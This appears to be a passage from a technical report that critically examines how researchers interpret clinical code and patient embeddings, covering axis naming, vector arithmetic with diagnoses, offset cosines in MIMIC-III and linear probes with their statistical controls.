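Wang and colleagues report that lupus nephritis has cosines of 0.93 with hydroxychloroquine, 0.92 with prednisone and 0.90 with methylprednisolone, so a direction that ranks one of these items highly will usually rank the others highly too. This probably explains why axes 180 and 274 share six of their ten items, which is strange if they stand for two concepts. Laboratory tests also fill five of the twenty places on these two lists, although they are only 35 of the 10,469 items. That would make sense if frequent items rank near the top of many axes. The lengths of the vectors would show how much of the pattern this explains.

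All ten items on axis 480, by contrast, are symptoms. But symptoms make up 80 percent of the vocabulary, so ten items drawn at random would all be symptoms about 11 percent of the time. Six of the ten concern rashes or other visible skin signs, which is a more specific pattern. Yet when Wang and colleagues examined three more axes as a check, their descriptions of all three included skin signs. Either many of this model's axes relate to the skin, or lists from lupus patients simply tend to contain skin symptoms.

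### Patterns that change with the data

The clinical studies did not compare their axes with random directions. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using a Google language model that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They embedded 624,712 sentences from four sources, then collected the ten sentences from a single source that scored highest on an axis or a random direction. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top scorers or randomly selected.

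| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten on an axis | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were rare in random selections of items, but random directions had them as often as axes did, so finding one is no evidence that an axis is special. The likely reason, as for images, is that the top items on any direction lie close together. Unusual items add to the effect. Among Quora questions, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, although the patterns persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed those sentences.

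Their main finding was that the meaning of an axis depended on the source of the sentences. On axis 221, the highest-scoring Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The highest-scoring Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four sources, an axis had 2.5 different meanings on average. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, so the highest-scoring sentences from one source can have little in common with those from another.

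An axis named "lupus nephritis" in a lupus cohort could turn out to rank patients in a general hospital by steroid treatment or by kidney disease of any cause. An analyst can easily check this if the model can embed new notes or patients. A table of code embeddings cannot take new items, but an analyst can sort the diagnoses, drugs and procedures separately by their scores on the axis and see whether the three lists suggest the same name. The top drugs on Med2Vec's axis 184 would support the name "epilepsy" if they were antiepileptics and count against it if they were painkillers.

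Some meanings do hold across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each axis into fifths and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one end to the other. In a single source, it did for 23 to 30 percent of axis-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It did in all four sources for 1.9 percent of pairs, which is small but still far above the rate expected by chance for all four. This check uses the whole axis, whereas a list of the ten highest-scoring codes in Med2Vec covers 0.03 percent of the codes.

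### What t-SNE plots can show

Papers on clinical embeddings often include a plot in which codes form coloured clusters. These plots are usually made with t-SNE, which *Visualization of medical concepts represented using word embeddings* (Oubenali, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) describes in a review of seven studies. The algorithm converts the distances between points in the original space into probabilities that two points are neighbours. It places the points at random on a flat map, then gradually moves them until the neighbour probabilities on the map match the original ones as closely as possible.

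Such a plot can show that diabetes codes lie near one another, but it shows nothing directly about axes. Its layout starts from random positions, and neither its horizontal nor its vertical dimension corresponds to a coordinate or direction of the embedding. Rotating the embedding would not change the plot if the starting positions were the same. Colouring the points by their value on one axis would show whether the high-scoring items cluster, but the items that score highest on a random direction may cluster too. Principal component analysis does plot the data along directions of the space, the ones along which the data vary most, but these are usually mixtures of many axes.

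The plots are weak evidence even about neighbours. Oubenali and colleagues found that two of the seven studies showed only hand-picked regions of a t-SNE map, and they conclude that a plot alone is not a sufficient evaluation.

### A test that an axis can fail

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) had introduced a fairer test, for topic models, before Med2Vec appeared. The researchers took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder and asked people to find the word that did not belong. The intruder had to be improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people could not spot it just because it was rare. Eight people answered each question, and the topic's score was the share who found the intruder. In one topic that failed, the five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people chose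 "taxis", which belonged to the topic. Someone naming that topic from its top words would have called it politics and dismissed "taxis" as an exception.

The topic models with the best predictions generally had the least coherent topics, so Med2Vec's axes need to be tested directly, even though it predicts future diagnoses well. Wang and colleagues ran an intruder test with clinicians, but on lists of nearest neighbours rather than axes. They also drew the intruder at random from the bottom half of the ranking, where a rare item might stand out just because it is rare.

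With six options, a guess is right one time in six. Suppose each axis gets one answer, such as the one most raters chose. The table gives the smallest number of correct answers that guessing would reach less than 5 percent of the time.

| Axes tested | Expected from guessing | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 7 |

With three axes, as in EHR2Vec, only a perfect score would count as evidence that raters did better than guessing. If raters can find the intruder on half of all axes, a study needs 12 axes for an 80 percent chance of detecting that ability. If they can find it on only 30 percent, the study needs nearly 60. Adding raters is no substitute for adding axes, because raters share the same associations and make the same mistakes, as in the taxi example. Picking out the best-scoring axes afterwards is also risky, because even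 if eight raters guessed independently, about six of 200 meaningless axes would get at least four correct answers.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticizes the test for being expensive and for giving only a yes-or-no verdict on each axis. Large tests are still possible for ordinary words. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) describes a test with 600 questions, one for each of 300 axes in two embeddings. Medical terms are harder to test because the raters need training. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) reports trouble finding enough qualified people and instead scores the axes against existing categories of medical concepts. Language models can now propose names automatically, but those names need testing too. One way is to name an axis from half of its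 top items and ask a second rater, who sees only the name, to pick the other half out of a mixed list.

If raters found the intruder more than one time in six, that would show that the top items belong together, which the BERT results suggest is true of most directions. To show that the axes are more coherent than random directions, a study has to mix in questions made from random directions without telling raters which are which. If raters find the intruder on 70 percent of axes and 50 percent of random directions, the study would need about 73 questions of each kind for the same 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Med2Vec has enough axes for that, and a clinician answering two questions a minute could finish all 146 in a little over an hour.

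## Vector arithmetic with diagnoses and patient groups

In vector arithmetic, a researcher starts with a concept, adds or subtracts embeddings that should express it, and checks where the result lies. This leaves less room to fit a name to a list than naming an axis does, because someone naming an axis starts with a direction and then looks for a concept. However, the arithmetic can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the concept.

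The idea comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near "queen". The offset from "man" to "king" supposedly represents royalty, so it should work from other starting points too. In general, the question is which item relates to b as a* relates to a. The usual rule, called 3CosAdd, chooses

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x \notin \{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a)$$

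where each letter stands for an item's embedding and x runs over the whole vocabulary except the three inputs. A medical version might ask which drug relates to hypertension as metformin relates to diabetes.

### Why the rule excludes its own inputs

Analogy results depend heavily on the exclusion under the "arg max". When Linzen (2016) removed it in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest item to b + a* − a was b itself in 93 percent of cases and a* in another 5 percent. The offset rarely moved b far enough to make any other item the nearest.

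Suppose b* is the right answer to a* − a + b, and the offsets a* − a and b* − b have the same length L and an angle θ between them. The arithmetic then lands at a distance of L from b and L√(2 − 2 cos θ) from b*, so it is closer to the right answer than to the starting point b only if cos θ is above 0.5. Cosines between word offsets are usually well below that, so the result usually stays closer to b.

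Once the inputs are excluded, the rule can succeed just because b* is the nearest remaining neighbour of b. Linzen tested this by ignoring the offset and returning b's nearest neighbour, which gave the right answer for 70 percent of plurals. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still gave 45 percent. Reversing a question should make no difference because it uses the same two offsets, but it lowered accuracy on common capital cities from 90 to 53 percent. The offsets did help, since overall accuracy in one of the embeddings was 60 percent, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour baseline. The 2025 review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* still lists returning input words as a weakness of the method.

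Vector arithmetic completes analogies about medical relations less accurately than analogies about plurals. In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) built a test called BMASS from 25 relations in a large medical thesaurus, such as the relation between a disease and its causative agent. They took 50 pairs for each relation and combined each pair with every other pair in that relation, which made 61,250 analogies. The embeddings were trained on journal abstracts, not patient records. Accuracy and two more lenient ranking scores stayed under 0.1 for most relations. These scores are far better than guessing among more than 200,000 candidate terms, but the offset still usually gives the wrong answer.

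Accuracy was much higher for a few relations, and exceeded 50 percent for the relation between a drug and its salt form. But Newman-Griffis and colleagues represented a term of several words by the average of its word vectors, and a drug usually shares its name with its salt, so the vectors in those pairs were already close. One question paired a salt of aspirin with aspirin as the example and asked for the counterpart of intravenous immunoglobulins. The top guesses were all variants of aspirin, such as "low-dose aspirin", which were still allowed as answers even though aspirin itself was excluded as an input.

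Averaging the offset over many known pairs seems to help. Yamagiwa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drug–gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings*, averaged the offsets from drugs to the genes they target. Adding this average to a drug's vector ranked a correct gene first for 30 percent of drugs, against 2 percent for a random baseline. A model trained directly on known relations reached 58 percent. But the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

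$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - d_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where dᵢ and gᵢ are the drug and the gene in pair i. Shuffling the genes among the drugs leaves the result unchanged, so this offset cannot contain any information about which drug targets which gene. It only moves a vector from the region of drugs to the region of genes. The information about the particular target is in the position of the drug itself, which is a useful finding about the embeddings but not evidence for a "targets" direction.

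### Adding symptoms to get a disease

Choi and colleagues added two diagnosis vectors from their skip-gram embeddings of primary-care codes, found the 50 codes nearest to the sum, and picked up to five diagnoses, five drugs and five procedures from those 50.

| Sum | Among the diagnoses picked |
|---|---|
| Fever + cough | Pneumonia, acute bronchitis, acute sinusitis |
| Hypertension + obesity | Hyperlipidemia, diabetes, chronic kidney disease |
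| Visual disturbance + eye pain | Tear film insufficiency, astigmatism, blepharitis |
| Weight loss + anxiety | Depressive disorder, insomnia, esophageal reflux |
| Hallucination + speech disturbance | Dysarthria, secondary parkinsonism, senile dementia with delirium |

These are all the examples in the main results. Choi and colleagues say that medically interesting sums were hard to generate and that they chose five intuitive ones, so the table cannot show how often addition works.

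The results also need no special directions. In their version of skip-gram, the probability of finding code c near code a grows with exp(v(c) · v(a)). Multiplying the probabilities for two codes a and b gives

$$p(c \mid a)\; p(c \mid b) \;\propto\; \exp\big(v(c) \cdot (v(a) + v(b))\big)$$

A code therefore has a large dot product with the sum if it often occurs near both parts. Pneumonia appears in records alongside fever and alongside cough, so its dot product with the sum of their vectors is large. Ranking by cosine, as Choi and colleagues did, also divides by the length of v(c), which changes the order somewhat. The sum would find shared neighbours like this in any embedding that reproduced the co-occurrences.

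A single code can give much the same list as the sum of two codes. The five diagnoses picked for fever plus cough include acute upper respiratory infection, and three of the other four also appear in Choi and colleagues' list for that infection alone. The three drugs picked for visual disturbance plus eye pain are the same as those for tear film insufficiency alone. A better test would be to choose many symptom pairs in advance and check whether the expected disease ranks higher for the sum than for either symptom alone.

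In *ClinVec*, Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to lists of symptoms. Their embeddings come from a graph of links between medical codes rather than from patient records. For nine diseases, they added up the vectors for the symptoms in the Mayo Clinic's description and compared the sum with the disease's vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.77, and it rose as they added rarer symptoms, which they take as a sign that the symptoms jointly describe the disease.

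A rise of this kind would occur even if the later symptoms were no more informative than the first. Suppose each of n symptom vectors has length 1 and a cosine of c with the disease, and any two symptoms have a cosine of ρ with each other. The cosine between their sum and the disease is then

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

If symptom vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.4 with the disease vector (c) and 0.3 with one another (ρ), the cosine between their sum and the disease vector is 0.40 for one symptom, 0.60 for five and 0.66 for ten. Adding vectors averages out what is peculiar to each and retains what they share, which may be no more specific than "lung disease". The symptoms of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for instance, had a cosine of 0.86 with lung cancer, higher than the average for correct matches. The upward trend also persisted when the researchers replaced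 the target with a related disease or added a random code. They present this as evidence of robustness, but specificity would require the trend to weaken for the wrong disease.

### Comparing offsets directly

Measuring the cosine between two offsets does not require a nearest-neighbour search, so it avoids the problem of the search returning one of its inputs. It does need a baseline, because unrelated pairs can also have parallel offsets. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured these cosines for 40 relations between ordinary words. The table gives the average cosine for two types of relation.

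| Pairs used for the offsets | Grammatical forms, such as plurals | World knowledge, such as capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 0.295 | 0.198 |
| Same words, wrong partners | 0.111 | 0.170 |
| Start and end words from different relations | 0.147 | 0.260 |

Pairs of completely random words had an average cosine of 0.000. For world knowledge, pairs with the wrong partners scored nearly as high as correct pairs, and pairs with mismatched relations scored higher. This happens because countries lie in one region and capitals in another, so every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. When Fournier and colleagues used the cosines to separate correct pairs from those with wrong partners, the AUC was 0.85 for grammatical forms but only 0.56 for world knowledge.

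A recent test on diagnosis codes gave much higher cosines. *SMI* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took the offset from a general ICD-9 code to a more specific one, such as from diabetes to diabetes with renal manifestations, and sorted 1,414 of these offsets into 418 groups by the added detail. The average cosine was 0.655 for offsets with the same detail and 0.080 for offsets with different details.

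The embeddings, however, average the word vectors that the language model BioBERT produces for each code's written description, and the groups are based on the same wording. Two descriptions that end in "with renal manifestations" gain nearly the same words, so their offsets would be similar even if BioBERT had learned nothing about kidneys. Broader groups, such as one that merged "kidney" with "renal", could have tested whether different words for the same idea give the same offset, but Song and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they merged clinically distinct changes. The comparisons within a group also include any offsets that start from the same general code, which are correlated for the same reason as offsets that share a control group. A stronger test would compare only offsets that start from different general codes and reword the descriptions, or use embeddings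 learned from patient records without any text.

### Antibiotic resistance and shock in MIMIC-III

The best-known clinical test of offsets concerns groups of patients. In *Deep Representation for Patient Visits from Electronic Health Records*, Escudié, Saade and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 44,147 of the 58,976 hospital stays in MIMIC-III and kept the rest for validation and testing. The network represented each stay as an embedding of 448 numbers. One part produced 192 of them from the notes, and the other produced 256 from structured data such as prescriptions, laboratory results, microbiology results and severity scores. The network's only training task was to predict which of 19 broad ICD chapters the coders had assigned to the stay.

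Escudié and colleagues then formed four groups of stays, with antibiotic-sensitive or antibiotic-resistant infections by *Enterococcus* or *Staphylococcus aureus*. The smallest group, resistant *Enterococcus*, had 87 stays. The researchers averaged the embeddings in each group and computed the offset from the sensitive average to the resistant average for each bacterium. The cosine between the two offsets was 0.394. They repeated the procedure for 54 pairs of bacteria with at least 25 stays, and the cosines ranged from 0.265 to 0.824.

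Escudié and colleagues did the same for shock, a dangerous failure of blood circulation. One offset went from sepsis to septic shock, and the other from heart attack to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly. The cosine between the two offsets was 0.577, and every group had at least 1,548 stays. They conclude that resistance and shock each correspond to "a particular dimension" of the embedding. By "dimension" they mean what this report calls a direction, since their method does not single out any coordinate.

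A cosine of 0.394 is too low for the vector arithmetic in the "king" and "queen" analogy to work. If the two resistance offsets are equally long, adding the *Enterococcus* offset to the average sensitive *S. aureus* stay gives a point 1.10 offset lengths from the average resistant *S. aureus* stay, which is farther away than the starting point. Adding 39 percent of the offset gets closest, but shortens the distance by only 8 percent. For shock, adding the full offset shortens the distance by 8 percent, and adding the best fraction shortens it by 18 percent.

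### How surprising a cosine of 0.394 is

Parallel offsets could still be evidence of a weaker common direction. Escudié and colleagues judge this by comparing the offsets' cosines with the cosine of two random vectors, which they say has a mean of 0 and a "variance" of about 0.05. They almost certainly mean the standard deviation, which is 0.047 in an isotropic space with 448 dimensions, while the variance is only 0.002. On that reading, a cosine of 0.394 is about 8 standard deviations from zero.

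But a network trained to predict 19 labels is unlikely to spread its variation evenly over all 448 dimensions, and Escudié and colleagues do not report how it is distributed. If the effective dimension d_eff were 10, the cosine for resistance would be only about 1.2 standard deviations from zero, and the cosine for shock about 1.8.

None of the 54 cosines is negative, which is better evidence than any single cosine. The pairs are not independent, though. Eleven bacteria would make 55 pairs, so the cosines may come from as few as eleven offsets. Chance would most easily produce this agreement if all the variation lay along one line, and even then eleven independent random offsets would all point the same way only once in 1,024 tries. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, provided that the offsets come from different patients. Sampling noise in small groups also tends to pull cosines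 towards zero, so the true alignment may be stronger than reported.

The groups may overlap, because a patient in intensive care can have both infections and the group definitions do not exclude such stays. Suppose all groups are the same size and a fifth of the stays in each group for one bacterium are also in the matching group for the other. The expected cosine would then be about 0.2 in any number of dimensions, even if the labels were meaningless. The shock groups can overlap too, since a patient with sepsis, a heart attack and the right drugs belongs to both.

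Escudié and colleagues define septic shock as sepsis plus treatment with a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and cardiogenic shock as a heart attack plus a vasopressor. The network's input includes prescriptions. Both offsets therefore contrast patients who received vasopressors with a wider group, and "vasopressor treatment" describes the common direction at least as well as "shock" does.

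### What the two offsets share

A simple model shows what the cosine measures. Suppose each offset is the sum of a shared part s and a part of its own:

$$o_1 = s + e_1, \qquad o_2 = s + e_2$$

Suppose also that s, e₁ and e₂ are at right angles to one another and that e₁ and e₂ are equally long. The dot product of the offsets is then ‖s‖², and the squared length of each is ‖s‖² + ‖e‖², so

$$\cos(o_1, o_2) = \frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert e \rVert^2}$$

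A cosine of 0.394 means that the shared part accounts for 39 percent of each offset's squared length and the rest is specific to the bacterium. For shock, the shared part accounts for 58 percent. If the offsets differ in length, the cosine is the geometric mean of the two shares.

The calculation doesn't show what the shared part represents. Patients with resistant infections may also be sicker, and a "sicker patient" component would align the offsets of every pair of bacteria, the pattern Escudié and colleagues found. *Enhancing comorbidity network inference with risk-enriched health trajectories embedding* (2026) similarly hypothesises that a shared risk factor inflates the cosine between two diseases, and it includes risk factors in the embedding to absorb some of that similarity.

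For the resistance offsets, there is a quick check. Take patients without these infections, compute an offset from less sick to sicker ones, and remove that direction from both resistance offsets. If each of them has a cosine of k with the severity offset, the cosine that remains between them is

$$\frac{\cos(o_1, o_2) - k^2}{1 - k^2}$$

| Cosine of each resistance offset with the severity offset | Remaining cosine between the resistance offsets |
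|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.63 | 0.00 |

A severity offset with a cosine of 0.63 to both would explain the whole result. If the cosines were lower, resistance or another difference between the groups would have to explain the rest.

### A comparison that could decide

A decisive test would need a null distribution from the same embedding and comparable patients. It should use stays held out of the network's training, with one stay per patient and each patient in only one bacterium's groups. Each resistant stay should be matched to a sensitive stay with the same bacterium and similar age, type of intensive care, recent antibiotics and severity before the culture. Matching on later events would be a mistake because a resistant infection can itself lengthen a stay.

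Let δᵢ be the embedding of the resistant stay in pair i minus that of its partner. The offset for a bacterium with n pairs is the average of these differences. Swapping the two labels in a pair only reverses the sign of δᵢ, so a permuted offset is

$$o^{\text{perm}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\, \delta_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \pm 1 \text{ at random}$$

Doing this separately for both bacteria and taking the cosine gives one value from the null distribution. After 10,000 repetitions, an analyst can count how many permuted cosines are at least as large as the real one. The analyst doesn't have to estimate d_eff, because the permuted offsets come from the same space and the same patients. To test all the bacteria together, the analyst would flip the signs for every bacterium in each repetition and use the average cosine, which accounts for the pairs sharing offsets.

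A confidence interval does not replace this test. *ReMAP* (2026), which uses a 100-dimensional embedding to study the brain, resampled its patients 2,000 times to calculate a confidence interval for each cosine between the directions of two clinical variables. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the cosine, but not how large the cosine would be if the labels were meaningless.

If the matched offsets for resistance still aligned far more than the permuted ones, that would be strong evidence of a common direction. The direction could still reflect how doctors treat resistant infections, because the embedding summarises the whole stay. It could also come directly from the input. Escudié and colleagues acknowledge that the input data contained information about resistance, and say that the network "reorganized" it into directions. Computing the same cosine on the raw structured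 data would test that claim. If the offsets were just as parallel there, the network would only have preserved a pattern already in the records.

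## Linear classifiers trained on patient embeddings

Escudié and colleagues subtracted one group's average embedding from another's, which ignores how patients vary within each group. A linear classifier accounts for that variation, which usually makes it better at predicting who has a diagnosis. Its direction may match the concept better or worse than the difference of means does, depending on what else varies in the embeddings.

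### Training a probe

To build a probe for diabetes, a researcher runs the model on many patients and stores their embeddings. The model stays frozen, meaning that nothing in it changes from then on. Each patient gets a label y, which is 1 if the record has a diabetes code and 0 if not. A logistic probe turns an embedding x into a probability of diabetes,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

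where w has one weight for each coordinate and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses. The probe's direction is w divided by its length. A concept activation vector is a direction of this kind.

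A probe starts out as a difference of means. Suppose that w is zero and that b already gives every patient the overall frequency of diabetes, ȳ. The first step of gradient descent then moves w along

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar{y})\,x_i = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average embeddings of patients with and without diabetes. If λ is very large, the probe stays close to this direction. With a smaller λ it goes on to correct the patients it still gets wrong, and w tilts away.

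Linear discriminant analysis, an older kind of classifier, gives a formula for where the tilt ends. If both groups follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix Σ_w, the best direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

and a logistic probe finds the same one, given enough patients and a small penalty. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions along which patients with the same label differ a lot. As Schmalwasser and colleagues point out, the formula reduces to the difference of means if patients within each group vary equally in all directions.

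### Diabetes and hypertension

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. Diabetes adds 1 to the first, hypertension adds 1 to the second, and each coordinate has independent noise with variance 0.05. Half the patients have diabetes. Hypertension affects 80 percent of patients with diabetes and 30 percent of those without it. The true diabetes axis is (1, 0), because adding diabetes without changing hypertension moves the embedding in that direction.

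The difference of means is (1, 0.8 − 0.3), or (1, 0.5). Its cosine with the true diabetes axis is 1/√1.25 = 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. The direction includes a hypertension component because hypertension is more common among diabetics.

The discriminant also needs the variance within each group. For the first coordinate this is just the noise, 0.05. The second coordinate also varies because some patients in each group have hypertension and others do not. That adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among diabetics and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 among the others, or 0.185 on average, for a total of 0.235. The two coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, so

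$$w \propto \left(\frac{1}{0.05},\; \frac{0.5}{0.235}\right) = (20,\; 2.13), \qquad \cos = \frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 2.13^2}} \approx 0.99$$

which is an angle of only 6 degrees.

This improvement raises the AUC only slightly, from 0.994 along the difference of means to 0.999 along the discriminant, but it matters for less typical patients. If one patient has only diabetes and another has only hypertension, the difference of means ranks them in the wrong order 8 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the discriminant.

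The discriminant is close to the true axis here because the first coordinate measures diabetes with little noise. If the noise variance were 1, the discriminant would be proportional to (1, 0.42), and its cosine with the true axis would fall to 0.92. A classifier trained to predict diabetes will use hypertension as evidence when the diabetes signal is noisy.

### Weights that cancel noise

In other cases the difference of means finds the right direction when the classifier doesn't. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warned brain researchers against treating large classifier weights as a sign of where a signal comes from. In its simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the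 first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second channel contains no signal.

The same could happen if one coordinate of a patient embedding reflected diabetes plus the length of the record, and another reflected only the length. A probe for diabetes with weights (1, −1) would be subtracting the second coordinate to remove record length from the first, but a researcher who saw the weights might conclude that long records are evidence against diabetes. If record length were unrelated to diabetes, the difference of means would be (1, 0), which correctly shows that diabetes affects only the first coordinate.

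Such weights can be larger than those on the signal itself. Haufe and colleagues also give an example in which the averages of two groups differ only in the first of two channels, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the direction in which the groups differ. It still classifies better than the first channel alone, with a correlation between score and label of 0.92 rather than 0.83.

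Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts a signal from the data, and they call the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of all the embeddings together. In the example with weights (1, 2), this gives a multiple of (1, 0), as it should.

However, the conversion turns the diabetes probe's weights, (20, 2.13), back into a multiple of (1, 0.5), the difference of means. It removes weights that only cancel noise, but it also restores whatever tends to accompany diabetes. In this case it restores hypertension, because the pattern describes every way diabetics' embeddings differ from other patients'. If the records list hypertension, a researcher can compare diabetics with non-diabetics who have the same hypertension status. In this example, the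 average difference is then exactly (1, 0).

In a test on medical images, the difference of means recovered the direction of a concept more accurately than the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, planted artificial concepts in images, including a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions and extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands. Comparing each image with and without the concept gave them a true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the difference of means had a higher cosine with the true direction, although the linear classifier's weights separated the images better. The result may not carry over to diagnoses, because diabetes, for example, often comes with hypertension, kidney disease and a longer drug list, whereas a pasted timestamp brings few other findings with it.

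The number of patients matters too, because the discriminant requires estimating the whole covariance matrix, which has about 100,000 distinct entries for 448 dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 images of a concept and 60 random images, often in far larger spaces, and found that their version of the difference of means classified more accurately than the full discriminant.

### Separating patients with meaningless labels

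A probe with many weights and few patients can fit almost any labels. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of the possible ways to divide n points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. For a probe with d weights and a constant, the share is

$$P(n, d) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n-1}{k}$$

The only assumption is that the points are in general position, meaning that in a space of N dimensions, every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent (Orhan, 2014, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*). This rules out coincidences such as two patients with identical embeddings.

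If the number of patients, n, is at most d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, a linear boundary exists for every possible labelling. At n = 2(d + 1), one exists for exactly half of the labellings. With embeddings of 448 numbers, a linear classifier can separate any labelling of 449 patients, more than 99.9 percent of labellings of 800, half of those of 898, and fewer than 0.1 percent of those of 1,000. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, it can perfectly separate 4,097 notes even if their labels are assigned by coin toss.

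A low effective dimension matters for cosines but gives no protection here. The probe can use a direction along which patients hardly differ as fully as any other, by giving it a very large weight. The penalty λ limits such weights, which is one reason to use it.

Cover also asked when a perfect fit to the training points determines the class of a new point. Often it does not, because several boundaries can fit the training patients perfectly but classify a new patient differently. In 448 dimensions, with a random separable labelling of the training patients, this happens for nearly all new patients when there are fewer than 900 training patients, about 29 percent when there are 2,000, and still about 10 percent when there are 5,000.

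### Held-out patients and shuffled labels

Measuring the AUC on held-out data guards against such empty fits only if researchers split the data by patient rather than by hospital stay. Many patients in MIMIC-IV have several stays, and if one patient's stays fall in both the training and test sets, a probe can identify the patient and repeat the earlier label.

In the permuted-label control, researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty. The average AUC on held-out patients should then be 0.5, and the repetitions also show how far it strays by chance. For n₁ held-out patients with the diagnosis and n₀ without it, the standard deviation under shuffled labels is

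$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

With 20 positive and 1,000 negative patients, the AUC of a classifier that performs at chance has a standard deviation of 0.065, so an AUC of 0.62 for a rare disease is unremarkable. Adding more negative patients hardly helps, because almost all of this variation comes from having only 20 positive ones.

How researchers shuffle labels determines whether they can detect patients who appear in both the training and test data. If they shuffle labels separately for each stay, two stays of the same patient get unrelated labels, so identifying the patient doesn't help a probe predict the label. If they instead give each patient one random label for all stays, an AUC above 0.5 shows that some patients are in both datasets.

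### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control for what a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

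| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network with the usual 1,000 hidden units did no better than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorised far more. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

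To test whether infections share a direction in a patient embedding, a researcher could randomly assign each primary diagnosis code to one of two groups and train a probe to predict which group each stay's code belongs to. If a probe for "infectious disease" scores much higher than this control, that would suggest infections share a direction. If it scores no better, a probe can look up codes one by one in the embedding, but the result is no evidence of a shared direction.

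Two later papers criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that random tags make a rather trivial task that does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe still learned the random tags with 74.48 percent accuracy, even though other evidence had marked it as the most selective. The paper attributed this to the hidden states, which make each word easy to identify. A high control score, and therefore low selectivity, may come from the hidden states rather than the probe.

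A diabetes probe could be highly selective even if it relied entirely on hypertension, because labels assigned by coin toss would have no correlated condition for a probe to use. High selectivity is therefore limited as evidence that an embedding encodes diabetes itself, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as an indication that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property in question.

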